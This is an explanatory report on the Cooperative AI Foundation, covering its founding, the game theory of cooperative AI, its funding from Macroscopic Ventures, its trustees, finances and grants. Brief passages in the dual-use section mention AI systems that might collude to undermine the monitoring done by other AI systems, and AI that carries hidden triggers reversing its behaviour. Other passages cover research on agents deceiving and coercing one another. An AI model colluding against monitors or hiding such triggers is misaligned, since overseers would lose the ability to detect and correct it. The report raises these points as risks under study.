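# The Cooperative AI Foundation: founding, funding, governance and grantmaking

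## What is the Cooperative AI Foundation, and why was it set up?

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that pays for research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. It gives grants to academics and research institutes, supports PhD students and runs an online seminar series. A Swiss nonprofit, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), initially committed $15 million to the charity. In November 2026, CAIF welcomed a new cohort of 14 PhD fellows and published blog posts on which arrangements get AI agents to cooperate and on recent security incidents involving several agents.

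### Two loyal agents, one bad result

Cooperative AI is the study of how to build AI systems that help machines, people and institutions cooperate. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed the term in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and wanted it to refer strictly to AI research that helps people and machines make themselves jointly better off. But a CAIF staff member collected six definitions while preparing for their job interview there, and concluded in a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, that people in the field had not yet agreed on one.

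For example, suppose two delivery companies work in the same city, and each uses an AI agent to route its vehicles. Each agent can share its live traffic data with the other or withhold it. If both share, both fleets get faster. But if only one shares, the other company's fleet gets faster and gains a lead, while the company that shared gets nothing in return. The delivery companies are only an illustration, but the payoffs are the ones Dafoe and colleagues use for the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Agent A's payoff comes first in each cell.

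| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A withholds** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 1 point by sharing and 1.5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −0.5 by sharing and 0 by withholding. So A gets half a point more by withholding whatever B does, and since the game is symmetric, the same is true for B. Both agents withhold and get 0, though each would have got 1 if both had shared. Both owners lose out even though neither agent malfunctioned and each made the choice that served its owner best.

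Better information would not help here, because both agents already know everything about the game. Talking would not help either, since an agent that promises to share still gains by breaking the promise. Dafoe and colleagues point out that a conditional commitment does help. If A can bind itself to share exactly when B shares, B can no longer get 1.5 and must choose between 1 and 0, so it shares. Repetition can also sustain sharing. If the agents meet again and again, and each responds to cheating by withholding for good, an agent that cheats gains 0.5 once and then loses 1 in every later round. With these payoffs, sharing survives as long as each round counts for at least a third as much as the round before it.

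Cooperative AI differs from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its owner intends. Both agents in the example are already aligned. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that works for them, and cooperation a "horizontal" one, between several parties whose wishes all count. Building nicer agents would not be enough either, because an agent that always shares earns −0.5 for its owner against a rival that withholds. Allan Dafoe, the paper's first author and a co-founder of CAIF, said in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that people who send an AI system to bargain for them will want a faithful delegate, so the research has to aim at making agents skilled at finding deals, not generous.

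Dafoe's real-world examples in that interview involved fairly crude systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms that behaved sensibly under normal conditions triggered one another and briefly wiped trillions of dollars from share prices on paper. On Amazon, two sellers' pricing programs each raised the price of a book in response to the other until it reached millions of dollars. In both cases the harm came from the interaction, and testing any one program alone would not have revealed it. These are not prisoner's dilemmas, and the owners would have wanted different programs had they foreseen the result.

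Dafoe also claimed that solving alignment might not even be necessary, because a world that coordinated well could use imperfect AI systems only where they were safe. This may be right, but it assumes coordination among governments on a scale that no research programme can guarantee. The table above is enough to support the weaker claim that alignment is not sufficient.

### From a workshop to a charity

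Dafoe worked on the paper while at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and his seven co-authors all had posts at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They had a first draft in August 2019. By June 2020 some of them were circulating a plan for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and they finished the paper for that workshop in December.

Dafoe and colleagues argued that AI researchers had been studying the wrong games. The famous successes in chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft all came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so agents could not learn to cooperate by playing them. Such games are unusual. Of the 144 distinct games with two players and two choices each, the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, they found that around 10–15% of citations to multi-agent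 work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. They acknowledged that keywords are a rough proxy. Researchers also had a good reason to study two-player games of pure conflict, which are much easier to solve mathematically. Dafoe and colleagues also argued for starting work on cooperation early, because it depends on shared conventions and protocols, and bad ones are hard to replace once many systems use them.

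On 4 May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors announced the foundation in a *Nature* commentary, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If they are right, developing it requires dedicated funding. GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* credits the 2020 paper with leading to the foundation's creation.

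The by-product argument has weakened since. In the 2025 interview the host, Rob Wiblin, objected that any useful agent has to cooperate, so companies will develop the skill anyway. Dafoe largely agreed. The remaining argument was that money spent early should make AI systems more cooperative, at any given level of ability, than they would otherwise be. Dafoe also doubted that very capable systems would cooperate well automatically. People can read one another's faces and roughly guess one another's aims, but an AI system may have stranger goals, or a hidden trigger that reverses its behaviour, and another system would have trouble spotting either. This position is more defensible than the one in *Nature*, but it is harder to test because it depends on how much sooner AI systems learn to cooperate.

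CERR gave brief reasons for its funding in a statement that the Cooperative AI Foundation published with the announcement. CERR described itself as a nonprofit that enables and coordinates research on improving the quality of life of future generations, and said it supported the new foundation's mission. It did not argue there that cooperation was a better way to help future people than other approaches.

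The legal steps took another year and a half. Companies House, the British company register, records that the foundation was incorporated on 30 June 2021 and dropped "Ltd" from its name eight days later. It amended its articles by special resolution on 17 November 2022 and filed a statement of its objects, or legally binding purposes, on 28 November. It was registered as a charity in England and Wales, under number 1201294, on 12 December 2022.

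### The mission and the legal objects

CAIF's mission is to support research that improves "the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all". The Cooperative AI Foundation explains the statement phrase by phrase:

- Supporting research covers academic grants, and also workshops, prizes, teaching materials and help for students.
- An improvement counts if it matters over the next 10 to 20 years or longer and would have been unlikely without CAIF's money.
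- Advanced AI means today's best systems, the powerful ones that CAIF expects within 10 to 20 years, and the networks of people and organisations around them.
- Cooperative intelligence means the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations. CAIF adds that the concept still needs research before anyone can define it fully.
- "The benefit of all" is there as a reminder that some advances in cooperative AI may not be good for everyone, so CAIF has to consider different perspectives and values.

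Two of these are less informative than they seem. The meaning of the central term is admittedly unfinished, and the last phrase raises a difficulty without giving a rule for settling it, so CAIF can't use the definition to decide whether to fund a project that would help some people and hurt others. An early version of CAIF's mission had "all humanity" where the later one has "all". Read literally, the new wording could include animals or even AI systems, but CAIF kept the same explanation beside it.

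By September 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation had widened the mission in its yearly strategy from research to "research and practice". Its managing director, David Norman, and research director, Lewis Hammond, wrote in the strategy that they sought to understand and "control" cooperation. They said they had avoided "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable.

CAIF's legal objects are broader than its mission and have no time horizon. According to the Charity Commission's *Governing document*, the first is to advance education and research for the public benefit, particularly research on AI with a focus on cooperative intelligence, and to spread the useful results. The second, which has no counterpart in the mission, is to protect public safety and health by promoting the safe use, development and regulation of AI systems. This second object gives CAIF a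 legal basis for policy work that has little to do with making AI systems more skilled. It would also cover a project to stop AI systems from cooperating when their cooperation would endanger the public.

The two texts also define cooperative intelligence differently. The mission defines it as a set of skills, and the cooperation may be entirely between humans. The objects define it as "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation" with AI systems or with humans. The difference probably matters little in practice, since the first object applies "in particular (but not exclusively)" to research on cooperative intelligence. Neither definition requires the cooperation to be good for anyone outside it.

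### The dual-use objection and differential progress

That gap leads to the main objection to cooperative AI research. An agent that understands what others believe and want can deceive them as well as find deals with them, and one that can make binding promises can also make credible threats. The CAIF staff member writes in the post that the list of cooperative abilities sounded dangerous on first reading, and still did after almost a year in the field.

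With the payoffs in the 2020 paper, the power to commit raises the joint result in the prisoner's dilemma from 0 to 2, but it doesn't raise the joint result in Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, they crash and get 0. A driver who can commit to going straight gets 1.5, because the other then does best by swerving. The total is still 2, the same as when both swerve, so the commitment only moves half a point from one driver to the other. If both drivers commit to going straight, they crash.

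Dafoe and colleagues raised the objection themselves, along with a second one: cooperation can harm outsiders, as when criminals work together or firms fix prices. In 2025 Dafoe considered a version of this second objection to be one of the programme's biggest drawbacks for safety. Developers may rely on some AI systems to monitor others, and systems that are good at cooperating might collude to undermine that monitoring.

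In 2020 they answered with the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. Gains in coercive skill should partly cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They also pointed to history, in which larger cooperative structures have tended to win out over smaller, parasitic ones. This cancelling out depends heavily on the gains in skill being widely shared. If one company or government has much better agents than everyone else, nothing offsets its coercive advantage. In 2025 Dafoe still described the hypothesis as only probably true.

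CAIF's answer is narrower. It favours abilities that raise welfare across a wide range of environments over abilities that serve deception or coercion equally well, a principle it calls differential progress. Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at CAIF, and Sammy Martin, a PhD student at King's College London, made the case for it in a seminar on 10 March 2022. In the published abstract, they argued that CAIF could fulfil its mission only by concentrating on such abilities, and that it would need a rigorous definition and a way to measure progress to know whether it was succeeding. They had early-stage work to present on both. CAIF later added the principle to its description of its mission, with a reference to the seminar.

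Dafoe and colleagues suggest that contracts, which need everyone's consent, may favour cooperation more than commitments that one party makes alone. This holds in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would sign a contract to share, but no driver in Chicken would sign one that gave the other driver 1.5.

Actual proposals are harder to sort. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) reported a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of coercive capabilities in AI systems. The grant summary gives the credibility of commitments as an example of something that serves both coercion and cooperation. The project should therefore rank low if it is judged by the ability it studies, which is dual-use. It looks much better if it is judged by its output, because Hatz plans to measure the ability and model its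 risks, not to train it into anything. But measurement can also be misused. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a good benchmark motivates researchers by giving them a target to improve on, and a developer who wanted a more coercive agent could use a coercion benchmark as that target. The grant is still easy to defend, but the defence depends on a guess about who will use the results, and Clifton and Martin's distinction between kinds of skill is no basis for that guess.

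Projects that build an ability are harder to judge against CAIF's definition. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University has a CAIF grant to make agents that quickly learn the norms and preferences of partners they have never met. A manipulator would want to learn the same things. Vinitsky plans to check whether the agents form stable coalitions with high welfare and resist exploitation in a game called Welfare Diplomacy. Good scores would be evidence of a benefit in that game, but CAIF's definition requires benefits across many environments. A reviewer would also want to know what the same agents do when they can gain by exploiting a partner.

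CAIF seems aware of how unsettled this is. In its call for proposals *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, it warns applicants that many capabilities are dual-use and asks them to separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. It also offers to fund research on how far the differential development of beneficial capabilities is possible. For now, reviewers can usefully ask how an application fits the principle, but they have no agreed way to score the answer. Some of the measuring now happens in-house. CAIF's Chandler Smith and Qi Guo gave its seminar on 5 November 2026, on the ability of AI agents to persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

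## Who pays for the foundation, and who controls it?

Nearly all of CAIF's money comes from the Swiss nonprofit that committed $15 million to it in 2021. A small board of unpaid trustees legally controls the charity, and one of them works for the funder.

### The founding funder

The funder started in 2019 as CERR and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It had assets of around $200 million at the time. It later became Macroscopic Ventures, probably between June 2024, when CAIF's chair signed accounts that still used the name Polaris, and March 2025, when an editor last updated the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* page, which uses the new name.

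Macroscopic's aims are more specific than the general concern for future generations that CERR stated in 2021. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists reducing existential risks from conflict (for example, through cooperative AI), preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic gave around $30 million in grants in 2025. Its profile on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, also lists animal welfare and puts its combined grants and investments at up to $100 million a year.

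These aims overlap with CAIF's, but Macroscopic treats cooperative AI as one way to prevent conflict, while CAIF also hopes that AI will help people cooperate on problems such as climate change. CAIF also depends on Macroscopic far more than the reverse. The $3.0 million that CAIF received for 2024 is about a tenth of what Macroscopic gave away the following year. Macroscopic can also support the field directly, as it did in September 2021, when it committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for a cooperative AI laboratory led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

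### An endowment in name only

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has no endowment in the usual sense of capital that a charity keeps and invests so that it can fund itself from the returns. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* shows endowment income of £0 in every period from 2022 to 2024, and all of the charity's funds are unrestricted, so the trustees can spend them on anything within its objects. Yet Hammond, CAIF's research director, called the $15 million an "initial endowment" in a 2022 job notice, and CAIF's website still used the phrase "philanthropic endowment" in May 2026. CERR's word in 2021, "committed", is more accurate, because the money has come in yearly instalments.

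The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* records £1,948,409 as the 2023 tranche of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. Its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* lists $3.0 million as the 2024 tranche of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic. These are almost certainly the same commitment, because at about $1.27 to the pound, £8.95 million equals $11.4 million and the 2024 grant income of £2.36 million equals $3.0 million.

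It is less clear how the $11.4 million relates to the original $15 million, because neither set of accounts mentions the larger figure. Money paid before the four years began could explain most of the $3.6 million difference, since CAIF recorded £2.42 million of grant income in the second half of 2022, worth a little under $3 million at the time. But the accounts don't give dates for the four years, and this explanation is wrong if they include 2022.

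Macroscopic's four years of funding include both 2023 and 2024, so they must end by 2026. Unless Macroscopic has agreed to continue, the last tranche has either arrived or will soon. CAIF seems to want other sources of money. Its advertisement for a chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), listed "building a diversified funding base" among the responsibilities.

CAIF still gets almost all of its income from Macroscopic, its founding funder. In 2024 it received £2,360,012 in grants, out of a total income of £2,368,177. Converted into pounds, the funder's tranche accounts for all of the grant income, so Macroscopic supplied about 99.7% of the year's income, up from 98.9% in 2023. Most of the remaining £8,165 was event funding.

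### Income, spending and reserves

| Period | Income | Total spending | Funds at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £2.42m | £0.09m | £2.46m |
| 2023 | £1.97m | £2.35m | £2.08m |
| 2024 | £2.37m | £1.73m | £2.72m |

The first row covers only six months because CAIF moved the end of its financial year from June to December, according to Companies House. CAIF was entitled to about £2.26 million of the income in that row but had not yet received it, and had only £201,436 in the bank at the end of 2022.

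CAIF ran a deficit in 2023 and a surplus in 2024 because it charged £1.81 million of grants to 2023 but only £1.03 million to 2024. It counts a grant as spent when it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions attached. Meanwhile, its spending on staff, events, consultants and running the grant programme rose from £354,771 to £683,843. Grants therefore fell from 77% of total spending to 59%. The average number of employees rose only from five to six, but staff costs more than doubled, to £381,545. The charity appointed its managing director in November 2023, so 2024 was the first full year with that salary.

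At the end of 2024, CAIF had £3.96 million in the bank and net funds of £2.72 million. The difference is mostly the £1.29 million it owed to creditors, of which £1.26 million is listed as "accruals and deferred income". This heading can include costs recorded but not yet paid and income received too early to count. Unpaid grant instalments are the most likely explanation, given how CAIF records its grants, but the accounts do not break the figure down. In their reserves statement, the trustees confuse the two totals by calling the £2.72 million "unrestricted cash funds".

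CAIF aims to hold enough money to cover at least three months of general operating costs, which it put at about £150,000 in the 2024 accounts. A year earlier it had put this at £25,000. That was far too low, since CAIF spent £533,680 on everything except grants in 2023, or about £133,000 a quarter.

CAIF had £2.72 million at the end of 2024, which was 18 times the new target, and the trustees describe its funds as "way in excess" of the policy. This comparison makes CAIF look more financially secure than it is, because the target leaves out new grants. At the 2024 rate of total spending, the money would last about 19 months, which seems a reasonable reserve for a charity that relies on one funder.

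It is harder to see why the money earned so little. CAIF held its reserves in cash and reported in both sets of financial statements that it did not use interest-bearing accounts. It had roughly £3.6 million in the bank at the start of 2024, which at 4% interest would have earned £144,000 over a year, nearly the whole reserve target. Exchange rates also affect CAIF's finances because it receives dollars and reports in pounds. It recorded a currency loss of £75,637 in 2023 and a gain of £38,918 in 2024.

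CAIF has since filed its accounts for 2025. Its company listing, *Cooperative AI Foundation*, shows the filing but no totals, and the Charity Commission's financial history stops at 2024.

### The trustees

CAIF is a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders. Its trustees are also its directors. They set the strategy, appoint the Executive Team and set its pay, approve the main policies, and decide on spending above £200,000. The Executive Team manages the foundation day to day.

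The accounts don't make clear who chooses the trustees. They refer to election and co-option under a "Trust deed", but the charity's governing document is a company's memorandum and articles. Endole's *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, a page on a company-data site, lists one "controller", which in British company law usually means someone with more than a quarter of the votes or the power to appoint most of the board. Endole's summary doesn't name the controller, and the entry may be out of date.

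The five founding trustees were:

- Allan Dafoe, the first chair
- Gillian Hadfield, now a professor of government and computer science at Johns Hopkins University
- Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic
- Ruairí Donnelly

All five were still in place at the end of 2024. CAIF had planned to recruit new trustees that year, but the search continued into 2025, when the board changed quickly.

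| Date in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Amodei leaves |
| 15 May | Hadfield succeeds Dafoe as chair; Audrey Tang joins |
| 6 June | Donnelly leaves; Jesse Clifton joins |
| 2 October | Thore Graepel joins |

Dafoe stayed on as an ordinary trustee. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, appears in the official registers as Feng Tang. Clifton, the former CAIF research analyst who argued for differential progress in 2022, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (Norman and Hammond, 2025) introduced Graepel as a Google DeepMind researcher who contributed to AlphaGo, the program that mastered the game of Go, and co-wrote two of the papers that launched cooperative AI.

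Horvitz has probably left too. Endole showed him as a director in November 2025, but by May 2026 he was missing from Open Charities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*, which copies the official charity register and lists Hadfield, Dafoe, Graepel, Tang and Clifton. CAIF's website still listed him as a trustee that month. The register is better evidence because charities must legally keep their entries up to date. The web page naming Horvitz contained Latin placeholder text and called the five-year-old CAIF "a new charitable entity". If the register is right, only two of the five founders remain.

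### From an acting director to a chief executive

CAIF had no permanent head for its first years. Lewis Hammond was acting executive director while a doctoral student at Oxford, according to Foresight Institute's *Lewis Hammond*. CAIF advertised for a chief operating officer in June 2022, and the person in that post left in May 2023. The trustees then restructured the leadership. They recruited David Norman as managing director from November 2023, Hammond became research director, and the two led the staff jointly.

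That arrangement lasted until 2026, when CAIF advertised for a single chief executive at a salary of £90,000 to £140,000. The pay and pensions of its three key managers had totalled £192,898 in 2024. CAIF said in the advertisement that advanced AI had progressed much faster than it expected, and that its activities, research priorities and even its understanding of cooperative AI might have to change. Candidates had to present their vision to individual trustees and then meet the full board.

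In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced on 8 September that Brigit Goebelbecker would start as chief executive in October. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and had worked there on strategy as its staff grew from dozens to hundreds. The announcement mentions degrees in public policy and business but no research on cooperative AI, so CAIF will presumably keep relying on Hammond, who remains research director, for scientific judgement. Norman's position under the new chief executive is unclear.

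### Overlapping roles

Clifton's position is the most direct overlap, because he is on the board of a charity that gets nearly all its income from his employer. Large donors often have someone on the boards of organisations they support, and English law requires trustees to act in the charity's interests, whoever employs them. Clifton also has only one vote among five or six. Macroscopic's main power over CAIF is that it can stop funding it when the commitment ends, which it could do without a seat on the board. But the seat makes it harder for the trustees to discuss the funder frankly, for example when they consider how to depend on it less.

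Google DeepMind has a larger presence. Two of the five trustees on the register, Dafoe and Graepel, work there, as do three of the seven advisers on CAIF's website (Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Natasha Jaques). CAIF, Google DeepMind and MIT created a contest for cooperative AI agents in 2023, and Google DeepMind is a partner in CAIF's 2026 fund. Much of the early research on cooperative AI came from DeepMind, so a board of specialists was always likely to include some of its people. The risk is that CAIF does too little to pursue questions that are awkward for a leading developer, such as whether its agents are safe to release among other companies' agents.

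Some advisers also work at universities that CAIF funds. Conitzer is the clearest case. In *Announcements*, CAIF described $500,000 for his laboratory at Carnegie Mellon as its first major grant. The same laboratory received $3 million from CERR. CAIF's 2023 accounts list another £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon without naming a researcher. Conitzer probably had no formal role at CAIF when it made the first award, because its advisers were still an informal group in 2023 and CAIF planned to give some of them official positions in 2024. Jaques is an assistant professor at the University of Washington, which appears in the grant lists for both 2023 and 2024. The accounts name only the university, so they don't show whether the money went to Jaques's group.

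CAIF and its main donor, CERR, had an older connection through Anthropic. CERR invested in the company's first funding round in 2021, according to the EA Forum, and also in its second. CERR therefore had a financial stake in a company run by a CAIF trustee, Amodei, until he left the board in March 2025. Nothing in the accounts suggests that CAIF gave Anthropic money.

### The safeguards

CAIF has told the regulator that it has policies for these situations. The Charity Commission's *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation* lists one on conflicting interests and another on trustees' conflicts of interest. It gives only the titles, so it doesn't show when a trustee has to leave the room or whether the rules cover advisers. The trustees received no pay, benefits or expenses in 2023 or 2024, so they also have no direct financial reason to favour anyone.

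CAIF also reported in both sets of accounts that it had no related-party transactions during the year and no outstanding balances with related parties. In charity accounting, related parties are mainly the trustees, senior managers, their close families and the organisations these people control. This is good evidence that CAIF did not buy services from a trustee's own company or give a grant to a manager's spouse. The auditor, Griffin, checked whether the record of such transactions was complete and gave a clean opinion on the accounts in both years.

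But most of the overlaps above fall outside that definition. A trustee's ordinary employer is not usually a related party, and neither is an adviser's university. CAIF made the statement in years when it received millions of pounds from its founding funder, so it evidently did not treat the funder as a related party either. The latest statement covers 2024, before Clifton and Graepel joined the board.

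The grant lists are also somewhat reassuring. Those for 2023 and 2024 include neither Johns Hopkins, where Hadfield works, nor University College London, where Graepel has a part-time chair. But the lists are incomplete, because the 2024 accounts give £278,142 for PhD fellowships as a single sum, without the names of the students or their supervisors. CAIF could easily settle most of the remaining doubts by publishing a register of its trustees' and advisers' interests and recording who stood aside from each award decision.

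## How does it choose what to fund, and where has the money gone?

CAIF recorded £2.85 million of grants in its accounts between July 2022 and December 2024, most of it for work at nine American and European universities. It rebuilt its selection process at the end of 2023 and again a year later, after an open call attracted about 350 applications and led to three grants.

### What CAIF will and won't pay for

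The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) judges possible research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, as many philanthropic funders do. It considers an area important if work there is likely to make advanced AI more cooperatively intelligent for the benefit of all, neglected if the work probably won't happen otherwise, and tractable if researchers can expect to make progress. CAIF therefore has little reason to fund work on a problem that several groups are already racing to solve, even if the result would matter a great deal within its own field.

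Neglectedness is hard to check because it depends on what would have happened without the grant. *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's (CAIF) 2025 call for proposals, acknowledges this and gives one practical rule: CAIF is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, which can usually attract other money.

The call also sets limits on subject matter:

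- A project must address a problem that involves several AI agents, or several people and at least one AI agent.
- Aligning one AI system with one person is out of scope.
- So is helping people cooperate to build AI. CAIF wants "AI for cooperation", not "cooperation for AI".
- Work on agents that all share the same goal scores lower, because CAIF thinks the most important failures occur between agents with different goals.
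- Narrow applications, such as coordinating self-driving vehicles, appeal to CAIF less than work that could benefit people on a very large scale.
- CAIF does not take teaching projects, advocacy, travel-only requests or applications for less than £10,000 through this call.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists $233,264 for a project by Ariel Procaccia at Harvard. The project is in scope because it involves one AI system and a group of people. Procaccia's method infers each person's preferences from their behaviour, then looks for a policy that suits the group. One option is to maximise the product of everyone's utilities. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher sum (10 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 9). Using the product also avoids having to compare how strongly different people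 feel, because doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every policy's product and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Applicants don't need a doctorate or a university post, and projects can last up to two years. CAIF pays overheads of at most 10% of direct costs. Large research universities usually charge government funders much more, so the cap may deter some of these universities.

### How an application moved through the 2024 process

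The 2024 call had four deadlines between January and October. A successful application went through five steps:

1. The applicant submitted a full proposal. CAIF had kept the scope as broad as it could.
2. CAIF's technical staff reviewed the proposal and decided whether to send it out. When they could not keep up, CAIF hired contractors to help.
3. Outside researchers reviewed it, mostly as volunteers.
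4. The Grantmaking Committee, which consisted of CAIF's advisers and sometimes other senior researchers, recommended approval or rejection.
5. The trustees or the Executive Team made the final decision, depending on the size of the grant.

Starting with the third deadline, CAIF added a second committee stage after the internal review, in response to feedback from the trustees. This stage let committee members overrule the internal reviewers' choice of which proposals to send out. Each committee stage slowed the process by about a week.

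At the last step, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2023 accounts, the trustees decided on grants above £200,000 and the Executive Team on smaller ones. In the 2024 accounts, the limit for grants is £50,000, although it is still £200,000 for other spending. This gives the trustees far more of the decisions. Of the nine research grants CAIF booked in 2023, three were above the old limit and eight were above the new one.

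### Why 350 applications led to three grants

The three grants were worth £657,000 in total, and the success rate was under 1%. Two more proposals, worth about £170,000, were still under revision at the end of the year. CAIF had planned to commit up to £1.57 million in 2024, including fellowships and small grants. It spent £1.03 million, or about 65% of that maximum, with the three grants making up 42% of the maximum.

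The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, published in December 2024, describes what had gone wrong with the program. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and many of the rest did not match CAIF's priorities. CAIF blamed its own failure to explain what it wanted. Senior staff also spent a lot of time on weak proposals, because CAIF kept doubtful ones in the process and wrote detailed feedback for many rejected applicants. Some applicants took any feedback as encouragement and resubmitted proposals that had almost no chance. Several others, whose ideas CAIF liked, never came back.

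CAIF had not funded any proposal without conditions or revisions. It concluded that more proposals would succeed if reviewers helped improve them before the final decision, so it redesigned the process around that idea.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Four | Two planned |
| First submission | Full proposal | Pre-proposal of up to two pages |
| Scope | Broad | Listed research areas only |
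| Feedback | To most applicants, after the decision | To shortlisted applicants, before the decision |
| Final recommendation | Committee of outside advisers | CAIF staff, with comments from advisers |
| Early-career track | None | Up to £100,000 for up to 12 months |

The 2025 call prioritized understanding and evaluating AI systems' cooperation-relevant capabilities and their propensities, or what they tend to do. *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a page on the grant-search site Granted AI, also lists incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people cooperate, and the monitoring of agent networks. The page lists these areas under CAIF's 2026 fund, but they probably come from the 2025 call.

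Moving the recommendations to CAIF's handful of staff gives a few people more power over funding decisions, which can lead to bias. CAIF had originally relied on outside advisers partly to avoid this. But the advisers had other priorities and different people took part in each round, so nobody learned from past decisions or answered for them, both of which staff can do better. The main checks on staff are that advisers can still make their own recommendations and that the trustees decide on anything above £50,000.

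CAIF also chose to tolerate more mistaken rejections. It expected to use about 40% fewer resources on the early stages while losing very few good proposals, since exceptional ones "tend to be easily identified". That is plausible, but to check it, CAIF would have to follow up some of the proposals it rejected.

The success rate is a poor measure of the field's quality because most of the 350 applications were not for the kind of work CAIF funds, and some were resubmissions. If a quarter of them had been in scope, for example, the rate among those would have been about 3.4%. The unspent budget is better evidence. CAIF had more money than it could spend on proposals it considered good enough, so a larger donation would not have led to more grants that year. The field may have had few strong researchers, or the strong ones may never have heard about the call. CAIF said it had done only limited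 outreach.

The changes seem to have increased the number of grants. CAIF had made at least seven by July 2025 that year, four of which it had not yet published. The three it had published were small, totalling roughly £150,000. In May 2026 CAIF's website still showed January 2025 as the deadline of its latest closed research call, so the second 2025 round may never have opened.

### Where the money went

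CAIF booked £12,750 of grants in the second half of 2022, £1,811,577 in 2023 and £1,028,238 in 2024. The table shows the 17 research grants CAIF had listed by July 2025. CAIF updated its list again in April 2026. The accounts list institutions but not projects, so the last column matches entries in the accounts to grants by institution and amount.

| Recipient | Subject | Sum listed | Sum booked |
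|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (Vincent Conitzer) | Game theory for advanced AI agents | $500,000 | £308,855 (2023) |
| Oxford (Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder de Witt) | Learning among other learning agents | £166,370 | Not in the 2023 or 2024 lists |
| Stanford (Tobias Gerstenberg, Dorsa Sadigh) | How people judge helping and hindering | $500,000 | £392,695 (2023) |
| Washington and Berkeley (Natasha Jaques, Sergey Levine) | Cooperation and negotiation in language models | $450,000 | £353,426 (2023) |
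| Harvard (Ariel Procaccia) | Serving a group with different preferences | $233,264 | £293,158 (2023), with the next row |
| Harvard (Matthias Gerstgrasser, David Parkes) | Leaders whose commitments get others to cooperate | $140,000 | See the row above |
| Cornell (Joseph Halpern) | Defining and signalling intentions | $123,682 | £194,277 (2023) |
| Bonn (Wolfram Barfuss) | Cooperation that emerges without design | €172,000 | £149,122 (2023) |
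| MIT (Dylan Hadfield-Menell) | The 2023 contest for cooperative agents | $134,175 | £110,044 (2023) |
| University College London (Akbir Khan) | Influencing how opponents learn | £10,000 | £10,000 (2023) |
| Michigan (Mithun Chakraborty, Michael Wellman) | Measuring how cooperative agents are | $347,424 | £276,001 (2024) |
| Washington (Max Kleiman-Weiner) | How norms emerge among self-interested agents | $293,574 | £233,416 (2024) |
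| Harvard (Finale Doshi-Velez) | Humanitarian negotiation | $213,707 | £169,401 (2024) |
| New York University (Eugene Vinitsky) | Adapting to new teams | $150,974 | Not booked by end of 2024 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (Mia Taylor) | Spite and other goals about others | £74,344 | Not booked by end of 2024 |
| Uppsala (Sophia Hatz) | Coercive capabilities | 639,830 SEK | Not booked by end of 2024 |
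| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | AI agents and international security | 373,000 SEK | Not booked by end of 2024 |

Most of the differences between the last two columns come from exchange rates. Stanford's $500,000 became £392,695 at about $1.27 to the pound. The three grants from the 2024 call were almost certainly those to Michigan, Washington and Harvard, which are listed at a total of $854,705. The accounts put them at £678,818 and CAIF elsewhere gave £657,000, which match the dollar total at rates of $1.26 and $1.30.

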